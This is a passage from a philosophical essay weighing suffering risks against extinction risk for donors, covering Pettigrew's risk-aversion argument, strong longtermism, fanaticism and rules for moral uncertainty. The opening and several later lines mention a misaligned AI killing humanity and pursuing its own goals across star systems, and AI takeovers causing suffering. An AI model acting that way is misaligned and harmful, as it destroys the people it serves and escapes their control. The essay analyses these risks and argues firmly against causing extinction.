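If a pandemic killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle space. If a misaligned AI system killed everyone, the system would remain and might use the resources of many star systems for its own goals. The suffering described earlier, in simulations or in the minds of digital workers, could then occur with no humans to object. Preventing this kind of extinction therefore does more than raise the chance that space is settled, because it may put compassionate people in control of the future instead of an indifferent AI system.

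Failed alignment work can also lead to worse outcomes than an AI that is indifferent to suffering. Besides the near misses already mentioned, Gloor lists AI systems that faithfully serve cruel or careless people, and systems that permanently ignore some kinds of minds because their designers fixed a definition of suffering too early. A system told to create as many happy minds as possible might create them in conditions that make some miserable. Even a well-aligned system could attract threats, because it would care about beings that can suffer.

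Whether alignment reduces suffering overall depends on how common and how bad near misses are. Suppose an indifferent AI system would cause 1 unit of suffering and an aligned one 0.1. If research replaces ten indifferent systems with nine aligned ones and one near miss, total suffering falls as long as the near miss causes less than 9.1 units. Nobody has a good estimate of how bad a near miss would be. Gloor concluded that, for people focused on suffering, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and very good if they concentrate on avoiding them.

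He recommends making AI systems corrigible, meaning that people can still correct them or switch them off, and he advises against trying to give early systems a complete set of human values. A less ambitious system that prevents an arms race might leave people more time to find mistakes. He also favors policy work that makes AI development less rushed. This advice should appeal to most people who want humanity to survive, whatever their N.

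These effects on suffering move the break-even point. If alignment money raises the chance of survival by a and also cuts expected suffering by a proportion d, then s-risk work is better when N exceeds E · a/(a + c − d), provided that c is at least as large as d. With E at 100 and a equal to c, the break-even N rises from 50 to about 67 if alignment reduces suffering half as much as s-risk work does, and falls to 40 if alignment increases suffering by that same amount.

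### Pettigrew's argument from risk

A person with an N of 5 should buy a ticket in the 100-ticket lottery only if she goes by expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that consequentialism doesn't require her to go by expected value. It ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how to choose under uncertainty, and many people reasonably accept a lower average to avoid a terrible result. He applies this to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure and improve the long-term future. He finds that someone moderately averse to risk should prefer hastening extinction to delaying it. He expects many readers to reject one of the premises because of this conclusion, and he remains agnostic himself.

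In his model, the happy future has 10 billion people living superb lives for a billion years. The miserable future has the same number of people in unremitting pain for the same length of time. He sets the chance of the happy future at 1 in 100,000 and of the miserable one at 1 in 10 million. He also assumes a 1% chance of extinction within a century, and a mediocre future otherwise. Since the happy and miserable futures are equally large, E is about 100. He compares a "Happy Future Fund", which makes extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000, with an imaginary "Quiet End Foundation", which makes a painless extinction more likely by the same amount. With an N of 1, expected value clearly favours the Happy Future Fund.

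He then uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. It replaces the probability x of getting at least a certain result with R(x). Pettigrew mostly uses R(x) = x^1.5. Someone with this attitude would accept seeing 35 new bird species for certain instead of an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which doesn't seem extreme. But the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 6.7 million, so she now prefers the Quiet End Foundation. For the tiny changes in probability that a donation makes, this has the same effect as raising N from 1 to about 316.

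The result depends on how she treats tiny probabilities, which her choice about birds doesn't reveal. A different curve, R(x) = 0.414x + 0.586x², makes her equally cautious about the birds but gives the happy future about 26 times as much weight as the miserable one, so she favours survival. Pettigrew's case therefore needs evidence about people's attitudes to one-in-a-million chances, as well as evidence that they dislike ordinary risks.

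Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who don't mind risk themselves. Suppose a climber is leading seven others on one rope. Five of the eight would risk serious injury to reach the summit and three would rather go down, but she has no time to ask. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the cautious among them. If so, donors who affect future generations should be more cautious than they would be with their own lives. Someone who favors preventing extinction can reply that turning back, unlike extinction, leaves the climbers alive, and that many cautious people would count extinction among the harms to avoid.

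Pettigrew also considers the objection that art, science and knowledge might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. He answers that, with his original risk curve, such goods reverse the verdict only if they more than double the value of the happy future. With a slightly more cautious curve, even multiplying that value by eight isn't enough. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo describes a recent view that humanity's existence has value apart from the welfare of future people. Pettigrew doubts that this helps, because humans' value lies in their potential, which they never fulfil in the miserable future.

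A technical objection is that his method can overrule a choice everyone prefers. He gives a case in which two people with different attitudes to risk both prefer one coin-toss gamble, although another would produce more total welfare whichever way the coin lands. He replies that anyone who maximises total welfare must accept this, including a longtermist who uses ordinary expected value. The problem is therefore not specific to risk aversion, but it may add to a reader's doubts about judging outcomes by total welfare.

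His conclusion is least secure when money can improve the future as well as prolong it. If both imaginary charities also make good futures more likely relative to miserable ones, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice under his original curve, though not under much more cautious ones. The abstract of another version of *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* therefore claims only that such theories don't always recommend longtermist projects.

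Pettigrew doesn't compare these options with a project that could reduce the chance of the miserable future by the same proportion as the Quiet End Foundation does, without making the happy future less likely. By his own measure of value, such a project is better than hastening extinction, however risk-averse someone is. So if his argument succeeds, it gives a cautious donor a reason to fund s-risk work.

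### Why writers on s-risks reject causing extinction

Someone whose N exceeds E may think work to prevent extinction does harm, but it doesn't follow that she should obstruct it, let alone try to end humanity. Gloor says that people focused on suffering should not increase extinction risks, and Althaus and Gloor ask them to complement other people's efforts to secure a long future instead of opposing them.

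One of their reasons for cooperating is that nearly everyone wants to live and wants their children to live. Gloor holds that morality includes respecting other people's goals as well as caring about suffering. Cooperation also has practical benefits, since s-risk researchers need the trust of AI developers and of people who work on preventing extinction. An attempt to cause a catastrophe, or even a reputation for wanting one, would destroy that trust and discredit the concern for suffering.

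Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. A person who is sure today that no happiness can outweigh torture may change her mind, and extinction would leave no chance to correct the mistake. The facts are just as uncertain. E could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than she thinks. Gloor estimates that survivors of a catastrophe would probably rebuild, so a catastrophe that left survivors might lead to more suffering than it prevented.

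A person who reasons her way to mass killing should also suspect the reasoning. People have often convinced themselves that a terrible act would serve a greater good, then caused the harm without achieving the good. She is far more likely to have made an error, or to have let despair distort her judgement, than to have correctly calculated the value of the whole future. A sensible consequentialist will therefore follow a firm rule against such acts, even when a new estimate seems to favour one.

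In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that total utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AI systems, because their theory counts happiness equally whoever feels it. The hope for vast happiness has much less force for someone with a high N, who would worry that some of those systems might suffer. But Hendrycks also objects to letting a few people gamble with everyone's survival, and that objection applies to her if she would accept extinction to prevent suffering.

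Participants in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* replied that a utilitarian can favour human survival, since AI systems may be unable to feel anything or may have bad lives. They also complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions. One added that even someone who wants a future of happy machines has to solve alignment first, because a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal instead. These replies show that utilitarians usually have good reasons to protect humanity, but the reasons depend on forecasts that could change. A rule against gambling with other people's survival would protect humanity even if they did.

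## How do consequentialists divide attention between existential harms and other harms?

The donor with $1,000 has so far been choosing between two ways of influencing the distant future. She could also buy mosquito nets to protect children from malaria this year, or fund a campaign to get hens out of cages. Many consequentialists would put the survival of humanity ahead of both, mainly because so many people might live in the future.

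### Parfit's last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The second war would kill about 80 million more people at today's population, but it would also leave no survivors to rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion.

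Parfit's ranking depends on three claims: survivors would probably recover, their descendants' lives would be good on balance, and it is a loss if those lives never begin. Someone rejects the second claim if their exchange rate N exceeds the expected ratio E. People who care only about those who already exist can accept the second claim but not the third, so they can think the deaths of the last 1% are no worse than any other 80 million deaths.

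### Bostrom's rule and strong longtermism

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians who are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed that people acting for the impartial good follow a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

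The rule works best if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can produce one in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it holds, we can improve the future greatly only by moving the world from the near-worthless group to the high-value one.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends money that could go to any cause. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after about a century from now.

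They begin by measuring benefits as expected total welfare, but think most of their argument holds under other assumptions. Their main factual premises are that the expected number of future beings is vast and that people today can affect which long-lasting state civilisation ends up in. They cite estimates of 10^14 future lives if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, 10^36 if biological humans settle the Milky Way, and 10^45 if digital minds do.

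For comparison, they take mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as a rough upper limit on what money can achieve in the near term. At that rate, a billion dollars would save 250,000 lives. Even in the smallest of these futures, a billion dollars spent on survival would match that if it raised humanity's chance of surviving by one in 400 million.

This doesn't by itself put extinction ahead of s-risks, since both affect the far future. It also doesn't mean that everyone should work on the far future regardless of what others are doing. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) explain in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism covers a small set of risks and the present marginal value of reducing them. If funding for those risks grew enough, the next dollar might do more good elsewhere.

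### A vast harm in a vaster future

An s-risk can be enormous and still make little difference to this calculation. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The victims outnumber everyone now alive by more than a million billion to one, but there are ten billion happy beings for each victim, so they classify the event as an s-risk and not an existential risk.

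Suppose that each happy being adds one unit of good and each unhappy being one equally intense unit of suffering. Preventing the event for certain is worth N × 10^25. Raising the chance that the happy future exists by p is worth p × 10^35. The two are equal when

p = N × 10^-10

For someone with an N of 1, preventing all this suffering is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by one in ten billion. With an N of a million, it is worth a rise of one in ten thousand. With an N of 10^10, the suffering makes the whole future worth no more than an empty universe.

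In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor allow that the event curtails humanity's potential in a weak sense, because the victims could have been happy instead. Making them happy would be worth (N + 1) × 10^25, which doubles the gain when N is 1 but hardly changes it when N is a million.

In practice, money changes the probability of either outcome only slightly. If one grant could either raise the chance of survival by one in a million or cut the chance of the event by the same amount, a person with an N of 100 would get 100 million times as much value from survival. At ordinary exchange rates, an s-risk justifies moving money only if it involves suffering on something like the scale of the happiness in a good future, or is extraordinarily easy to prevent.

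Strict followers of maxipok would have a different problem. Because the event isn't an existential catastrophe, they would ignore it even if N is a billion, when it destroys a tenth of the future's value.

### Improving the future against securing it

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that includes such partial losses. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes expected value by

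(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better. Suppose a strong world government would remove a 1% risk that terrorists wipe out humanity, but would lock in authoritarian control that makes all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future was worth 1 before, the change is 0.01 − 0.05, a loss of 4%, yet the government is still the better choice under Maxipok. On these figures, it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) uses the same example.

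The example assumes that the damage lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that it could, because advanced AI may soon allow people to make values and institutions permanent, including the legal rights of digital minds. The paper also argues against Dichotomy by pointing out that groups with different values may divide the resources of space, which could make the future a quarter or three quarters as good as the best possible future.

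William MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (2025) argues for improving the future as well as securing it. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve on average 10% of the best it could, the expected value of the future is 8% of the maximum. Removing all extinction risk would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

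But this compares complete solutions, while a donor can only fund part of a solution. If a dollar made 100 times as much progress against extinction as towards an ideal society, extinction work would still do more good. Donors also have to weigh s-risk work against other ways of improving the future, such as preventing a dictatorship that would be drab but not cruel. A high N favours s-risk work over those alternatives.

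### Factory farming and disease on the same scale

Farmers kill about 70 billion land animals for meat every year. The table counts each one as one of the unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example, which is generous because most are chickens that live only a few weeks. For disease, the table uses an upper limit in which everyone now alive is severely ill.

| Harm prevented for certain | Beings affected | Equivalent rise in the chance of a future with 10^35 happy beings | Equivalent rise for a future with 10^14 |
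|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor's event | 10^25 | N × 10^-10 | Does not fit in so small a future |
| One year of factory farming | 7 × 10^10 | N × 7 × 10^-25 | N × 0.07 percentage points |
| Severe illness of everyone alive | 8 × 10^9 | N × 8 × 10^-26 | N × 0.008 percentage points |

If we assume the larger future, present suffering hardly counts compared with existential risk, even with an N of a billion, but if we assume the smaller one, it can carry comparable weight. In the smaller future, with an N of 10, preventing a year of factory farming is worth as much as raising humanity's chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. If a chicken's life counts for only a thousandth as much as a human life, the figure falls to 0.0007 points, but a reform that lasts a century would raise it to 0.07.

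A higher N makes present suffering more important relative to survival, but it doesn't change how the hens' suffering compares with s-risks, because N multiplies both. Cutting the chance of Althaus and Gloor's event by seven in 10^15 would prevent as much expected suffering as abolishing factory farming for a year. Someone who cares only about suffering can therefore give the distant future as much priority as a classical utilitarian does.

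Greaves and MacAskill leave factory farming out of their benchmark to avoid comparing species, though they accept that work on it might be more cost-effective than mosquito nets. In an overview of its research on alternatives to expected value, Rethink Priorities found that causes are much closer in cost-effectiveness if only the next few generations count. In that case, existential-risk work is competitive with animal welfare work and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work.

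Longer forecasts often assume that humanity is in a "time of perils", with a high risk of extinction now and a very low one later. If the risk instead stays at 10% every century, humanity survives for about nine more centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that is 90 billion lives, which is about a thousandth of 10^14 and not much more than the number of land animals killed for meat in a year.

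### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

The largest future considered possible tends to dominate the expected number of future lives, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the total. Critics call this reasoning fanatical when it leads people to give up a guaranteed benefit for a minuscule chance of an enormous one. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. He can promise enough to make the trade look worthwhile, however little you believe him.

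According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving 10,000 instead. That seems a good trade, and so does another that again multiplies the number of people by ten and the chance of success by 0.99. But after 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 540 million. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, although it looks as good as those you accepted.

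They also reply that the probabilities might not be small enough to cause the problem. This is more convincing for a government than for an individual. Even if the chance of extinction this century is 10%, the chance that one donor's $1,000 prevents it is tiny. Voters in a large election also have a tiny chance of changing the result, and few people think it fanatical to vote. For s-risks, though, the disaster may also be very unlikely, which makes the donor's chance of preventing it even smaller.

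Another way to avoid fanaticism is to set an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds that this can lead to extreme pessimism. A limit on badness is harder to accept, because a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. Suppose a utopia for 100 billion people is already close to the best possible outcome, and misery across the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach would be more than 10^22 times as bad as utopia is good. Then a one in 10^22 chance of that misery is enough to make human survival bad in expectation. So someone who sets a limit only on goodness may end up fanatical about hells instead of utopias.

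### Not knowing which way an action pushes

Expected value is of little use if the donor can't tell whether her gift helps or harms. Suppose she thinks the gift will change the chance of a good future by somewhere between −1 and +3 in a billion, and sees no reason to favour any figure in that range. She could use the midpoint as the expected value, but that choice would be arbitrary.

Mosquito nets raise the same problem for a strict consequentialist, because the children they save may have descendants who affect politics, technology and the treatment of animals for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill leave these effects out of their $4,000 benchmark. If nobody can predict the distant effects of any action, that undermines the case for nets as well as the case for preventing s-risks.

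In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and an earlier essay, Vinding doubts that people are completely clueless about the long-term effects of their actions, but asks what would follow if they were. He imagines someone with 95% confidence in a view that counts all consequences and 5% in one that counts only those she can realistically assess. If she can get no guidance from the first view, she can follow the second. In one of his illustrative models, which discounts later effects and assumes steady population growth, 99% of the value she can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which assumes expansion into space, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years.

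This would give present suffering a much larger role, though s-risks that might begin within a few centuries would still count. But this result holds only if the first view favours no action over any other. If it favours one even slightly, the stakes under that view could be large enough to outweigh a view held with 5% confidence.

Vinding instead asks what a compassionate person would do. A general who can stop his soldiers torturing people should stop them, even if he can't predict the effects a thousand years later. Compassion also gives him a reason to help more victims when he can. Compassion is a good guide to suffering in front of him, but a donor can't use it to decide how much to spend on beings who may never exist.

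### Three kinds of risk aversion

Donors who dislike risk may mean different things by it, and Rethink Priorities finds that these attitudes favour different causes.

People who are averse to bad outcomes give extra weight to the worst possible ones. Rethink Priorities says this strengthens the case for existential-risk work, because extinction would be a catastrophe. Pettigrew concluded that it weakens the case for preventing extinction, because his model included a possible future worse than extinction.

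Other people mainly want to avoid achieving nothing or making things worse. Suppose $1,000 can either spare five beings for certain or give a one in a million chance of sparing ten million. The gamble spares ten on average, but someone who raises the probability to the power of 1.5, as in Pettigrew's model, values it like sparing only 0.01 beings for certain. Rethink Priorities finds that this attitude tends to favour people over shrimps and existing people over possible ones. It would also count heavily against most s-risk work. However, beings in misery have no reason to care which donor helps them, and if a million donors faced the same choice independently, they would spare ten million beings on average by gambling and only five million by choosing the certain option.

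A third group dislikes uncertain probabilities. S-risk work does badly by this standard too, since the published guesses at the risk are rough, while field evidence supports the figures for mosquito nets. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund better estimates, but a weaker reason to assume that s-risk work has low value, because the current estimates could be too low or too high.

### When the victims get none of the benefit

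In the ten-billion-to-one future, expected value allows the happiness of some beings to make up for the misery of others. Knutsson rejects this way of deciding in his 2025 paper on the ethics of risk. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for another person's "pure benefit", one that doesn't relieve anything bad.

For example, a driver taking an injured person to hospital is allowed to slightly endanger pedestrians by hurrying if she could prevent a lifetime of pain, but not if she would only increase a passenger's pleasure. Knutsson applies this to settling space for the sake of happy lives. The people who would suffer if it went wrong can't consent now, and they probably wouldn't be the ones who would be happy if it went well.

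Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least not increase it. He treats extinction by violence or disease much like any other mass death, so for him ten billion deaths differ from ten million only in number. This contradicts Parfit, who thought that losing the last survivors also meant losing the whole future.

Knutsson sees an advantage in relieving present suffering because some of this work, such as easing an older person's joint pain, creates little risk for anyone. He also suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that make them better able to defend themselves, which could reduce suffering now and discourage more dangerous wars later. He doesn't object to a strong focus on s-risks, but he wants significant resources to go to people and animals already in distress.

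His analysis counts less against the donor's pandemic work than against settling space. Preventing a pandemic isn't a pure benefit, because it spares people the harms of illness and death. It is also unclear whether saving someone's life imposes a risk on that person's future grandchildren. Knutsson notes that saving lives makes later suffering possible, but if that were enough to make it wrong, ordinary medicine would be wrong too.

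Greaves and MacAskill argue that non-consequentialists, too, should often prioritize the far future. They assume that people should choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral constraint forbids it. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this an extremely modest principle. But Knutsson's objection to imposing extreme risks may be such a constraint. In a working paper, Heikkinen finds that strong longtermism also conflicts with moral views that limit how far small benefits to many people can together outweigh a large harm to one.

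### Is attention a fixed stock?

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared this talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. The complaint is about distraction, so it could be right even if extinction would be far worse than any present harm. But it holds only if people who worry more about one danger worry less about another.

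Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that people can care about both, and that good regulation of AI has to deal with both. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable species-threatening risk from AI.

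Taking a risk seriously doesn't settle how much to spend on it. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. If only people now alive count, removing that risk does as much good as spending $3.2 million on mosquito nets at $4,000 per life saved. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a leading argument for those claims. He doubts that AI systems with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and suggests that such doubts make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive. They also weaken the case for worrying about s-risks from AI takeovers, but not about s-risks from people using AI to be cruel.

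The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three preregistered online survey experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

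This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry, at least just after reading a few headlines. But survey participants can call every risk serious without giving anything up, while a minister with one free hour or a donor with $1,000 has to leave something out. To find out whether talk of extinction diverts money, researchers would have to track what funders and legislators do, or at least have participants divide a fixed sum. Even if funding shifted, money could have moved from one cause to another or the total could have grown. Price himself accepts that limited time and money force people to choose.

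## What if one is unsure how much suffering should count?

A donor has to decide where her $1,000 goes this year even if she is unsure how much suffering should count. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that happiness and suffering count equally, so her exchange rate N should be 1, and a 10% chance that N should be 1,000.

This differs from being sure that N is 2, because she has no single N to compare with the break-even point and is certain that any number between 1 and 1,000 is wrong. If she knew which of her two views was right, she would either leave her money where it is or move all of it.

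Suppose also that she expects the future to hold 100 units of good for each unit of suffering, and that both kinds of work are equally effective, so the break-even N is 50. Philosophers have proposed several rules for people in her position, and where she should donate depends on which rule she follows.

### Following the most probable view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be right. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version in 2014. Under this rule the donor gives everything to pandemic work. Her 10% credence in the other view does not affect her decision, and neither would a credence of 49%.

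In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that the result depends on how one counts views. This is a serious problem for N, because hardly anyone is 90% sure that it is exactly 1. If the donor spreads her 90% evenly over twenty slightly different rates between 1 and 2, each gets 4.5%, and N = 1,000 becomes her favourite. Her whole gift then moves to s-risks, although she is 90% sure that it shouldn't. Gustafsson and Torpman would count two views as one if she is certain that she will never face a choice where they differ. But rates of 1.1 and 1.2 could differ on some choice, so she would have to count them separately.

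She can avoid this by choosing the option that is most likely to be right, rather than following the view that is most likely to be right. Pandemic work is the better option at all twenty of the lower rates, so it has a 90% chance of being right and she would choose it. But this rule, like the first, ignores how much is at stake. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee or divide it between them. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole drug to either patient might be extremely wrong, while dividing it is certain to be slightly wrong. Dividing it seems sensible, but neither rule allows it, because it is wrong on both of her views.

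### Averaging across views

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each view, the donor scores every option by how strong the moral reasons for it would be if that view were right. She then picks the option with the highest expected score, using her credences in the views as probabilities.

One can arguably assign a probability to a moral view even if the view is either true or false, with no chance involved. The thousandth digit of pi is also fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

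For the donor, the average N is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 100.9. This is twice the break-even point, so the whole $1,000 goes to s-risk work. About 99% of the average comes from the view she thinks is probably false.

This resembles the fanaticism described earlier, with an unlikely moral view in place of an unlikely outcome. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a theory on which killing the smallest insect is as bad as killing a human. Such a theory could dominate a person's decisions even if she barely believes it. Similarly, if the donor gives up N = 1,000 altogether but has a one in 10,000 credence in N = 1,000,000, her average is still about 101.

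### Why the average depends on the unit

The figure of 100.9 also depends on whether she holds the value of happiness or the value of suffering fixed. Suppose, more simply, that she thinks suffering is equally likely to count 100 times as much as happiness or just as much. If a unit of happiness is always worth 1, a unit of suffering is worth 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. With the same beliefs, she could instead always count a unit of suffering as 1. A unit of happiness is then worth 0.01 or 1, which averages 0.505, so suffering counts only about twice as much as happiness (1 divided by 0.505).

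For the donor with the 90% and 10% credences, fixing the unit of suffering reduces the average N from 100.9 to about 1.1. The table shows the effect on her decision by giving the value of spending her money on each cause, leaving out a common factor for how much the money achieves.

| Use of the money | If N = 1 (90%) | If N = 1,000 (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness fixed at 1: pandemic work | 99 | −900 | −0.9 |
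| Happiness fixed at 1: s-risk work | 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 |
| Suffering fixed at 1: pandemic work | 99 | −0.9 | 89.0 |
| Suffering fixed at 1: s-risk work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the first unit, pandemic work is slightly harmful in expectation and s-risk work is clearly better. With the second, pandemic work is 89 times as good as s-risk work.

Brian Tomasik's essay *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, published by Reducing Suffering, compares this uncertainty to a puzzle. One of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and you have picked one. The other seems equally likely to hold double your amount or half of it, which averages 1.25 times what you have, so swapping seems better. But after you swap, the same reasoning favors swapping back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as a fixed unit when it differs between the two cases.

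In an example from Tomasik, Jim has a fairly painless childhood, then gets cancer at 23 and dies after several terrible months. A traditional utilitarian might put his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative-leaning utilitarian who thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one could write this as +10 and −100, or as +0.1 and −1. Someone who gives the two views equal credence would value Jim's life at −40.5 using the first pair of numbers and about +4 using the second.

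Christiano disputed the claim that s-risks are a million times worse than extinction and recommended comparing expected losses instead of averaging the possible ratios. This works only when the doubt is about facts. If the donor knows how good a happy life is but not how intense some pain would be, she can measure both on one scale, and only one average is correct. If she doubts how much the pain should count, she can still divide one expected value by the other, but the answer depends on the unit she chose. Reducing Suffering therefore accepts averages over factual possibilities but warns against averaging different moral weights.

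### Can anyone fix the unit?

Doubt about N is often hard to classify as factual or moral, because a high N can reflect either how intense suffering is or how much it counts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use a similar case to argue for treating the two kinds of doubt alike. In their example, Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. This is a good reason to want one method for both kinds of doubt, but it doesn't supply the missing unit.

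They also think that comparisons between moral theories are often meaningful. If so, the donor might find her unit by asking why she takes the high N seriously. If she suspects that agony is much worse than she used to think, her opinion of happiness hasn't changed, so it makes sense to hold the value of happiness fixed. If she was moved by Fehige's picture of satisfied desires as a barrel that can never be more than full, she has begun to doubt the value of happiness, so it makes more sense to hold the disvalue of suffering fixed. The same credences would then give an average N of 101 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Many people will have been moved by both thoughts and won't be able to separate them.

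Another approach is to rescale the views so that each has equal influence. Under the zero-one rule, the best option on each view scores 1 and the worst scores 0. With only two options, pandemic work gets an expected score of 0.9 and s-risk work gets 0.1, so the choice follows the majority view. Tomasik doubts that the rule works in general. A person who is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or that of all animals would probably have to be selfish, since she can improve her own welfare by a much larger fraction than she can improve theirs. The rule also can't be applied to a theory on which there is no best or worst outcome.

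Adding an option the donor would never choose can also change the result. Suppose her list includes an act that would destroy 1,000 units of happiness and leave suffering unchanged. This act is the worst option on both views, so it sets the bottom of both scales. Her two real options then score almost the same on the N = 1 view but far apart on the N = 1,000 view. S-risk work now scores 0.92 and pandemic work 0.905, so she switches to s-risk work. According to Newberry and Ord, the most promising method of this kind equalises the variance of each theory's scores instead of the range, but such methods can still break accepted principles of rational choice.

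### Giving each view a share

A third kind of rule avoids comparing the views. Bostrom (2009) proposed one such rule, the parliamentary model, as a metaphor that wasn't fully worked out. The donor imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Ninety of her hundred delegates would represent N = 1 and ten would represent N = 1,000. The ten would have the same number of votes even if they represented an N of a billion, so they can't dominate the decision as they did in the average.

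In their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor use this model to argue that suffering reduction should get many votes in such a parliament, and that significant resources should therefore go to s-risks. That is right for someone with a substantial credence in a suffering-focused view, but someone with a 2% credence would give suffering reduction only two votes in a hundred.

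Even ten delegates out of a hundred don't always get a tenth of the money. Newberry and Ord tentatively suggest that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Expecting a lottery gives the majority a reason to offer concessions. If the delegates find no compromise, pandemic work wins by ninety votes to ten and gets the whole $1,000, just as it does when the donor follows her favourite view.

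A simpler rule is to divide the money in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it intuitive that someone with a 10% credence in a theory should use 10% of her resources as that theory recommends. The donor would give $100 to s-risk work and $900 to pandemic work. The rule does not depend on diminishing returns, so it applies to small gifts as well as large ones. Under this rule, being unsure about N also differs most clearly from having a low N. In this case, a small donor who is certain that N is 2 moves no money to s-risk work, while one with a 10% credence in N = 1,000 moves a tenth of her gift.

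Some large funders do something similar, called worldview diversification, where a worldview combines moral views with opinions about uncertain facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which spreads its credence over several worldviews and sets aside some resources for each, though they find its stated reasons somewhat imprecise. Rethink Priorities' fund uses 14 worldviews, which differ in how they weigh animals, risk and the distant future. Because some of them give no weight to anything more than 500 years away, the far future can influence the split without dominating it, as it would tend to do if one set of weights had to cover every view. The fund has no separate share for s-risks, so a donor who wants a tenth of her money to go to s-risk work can't get that by copying its split.

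### Bargains between views

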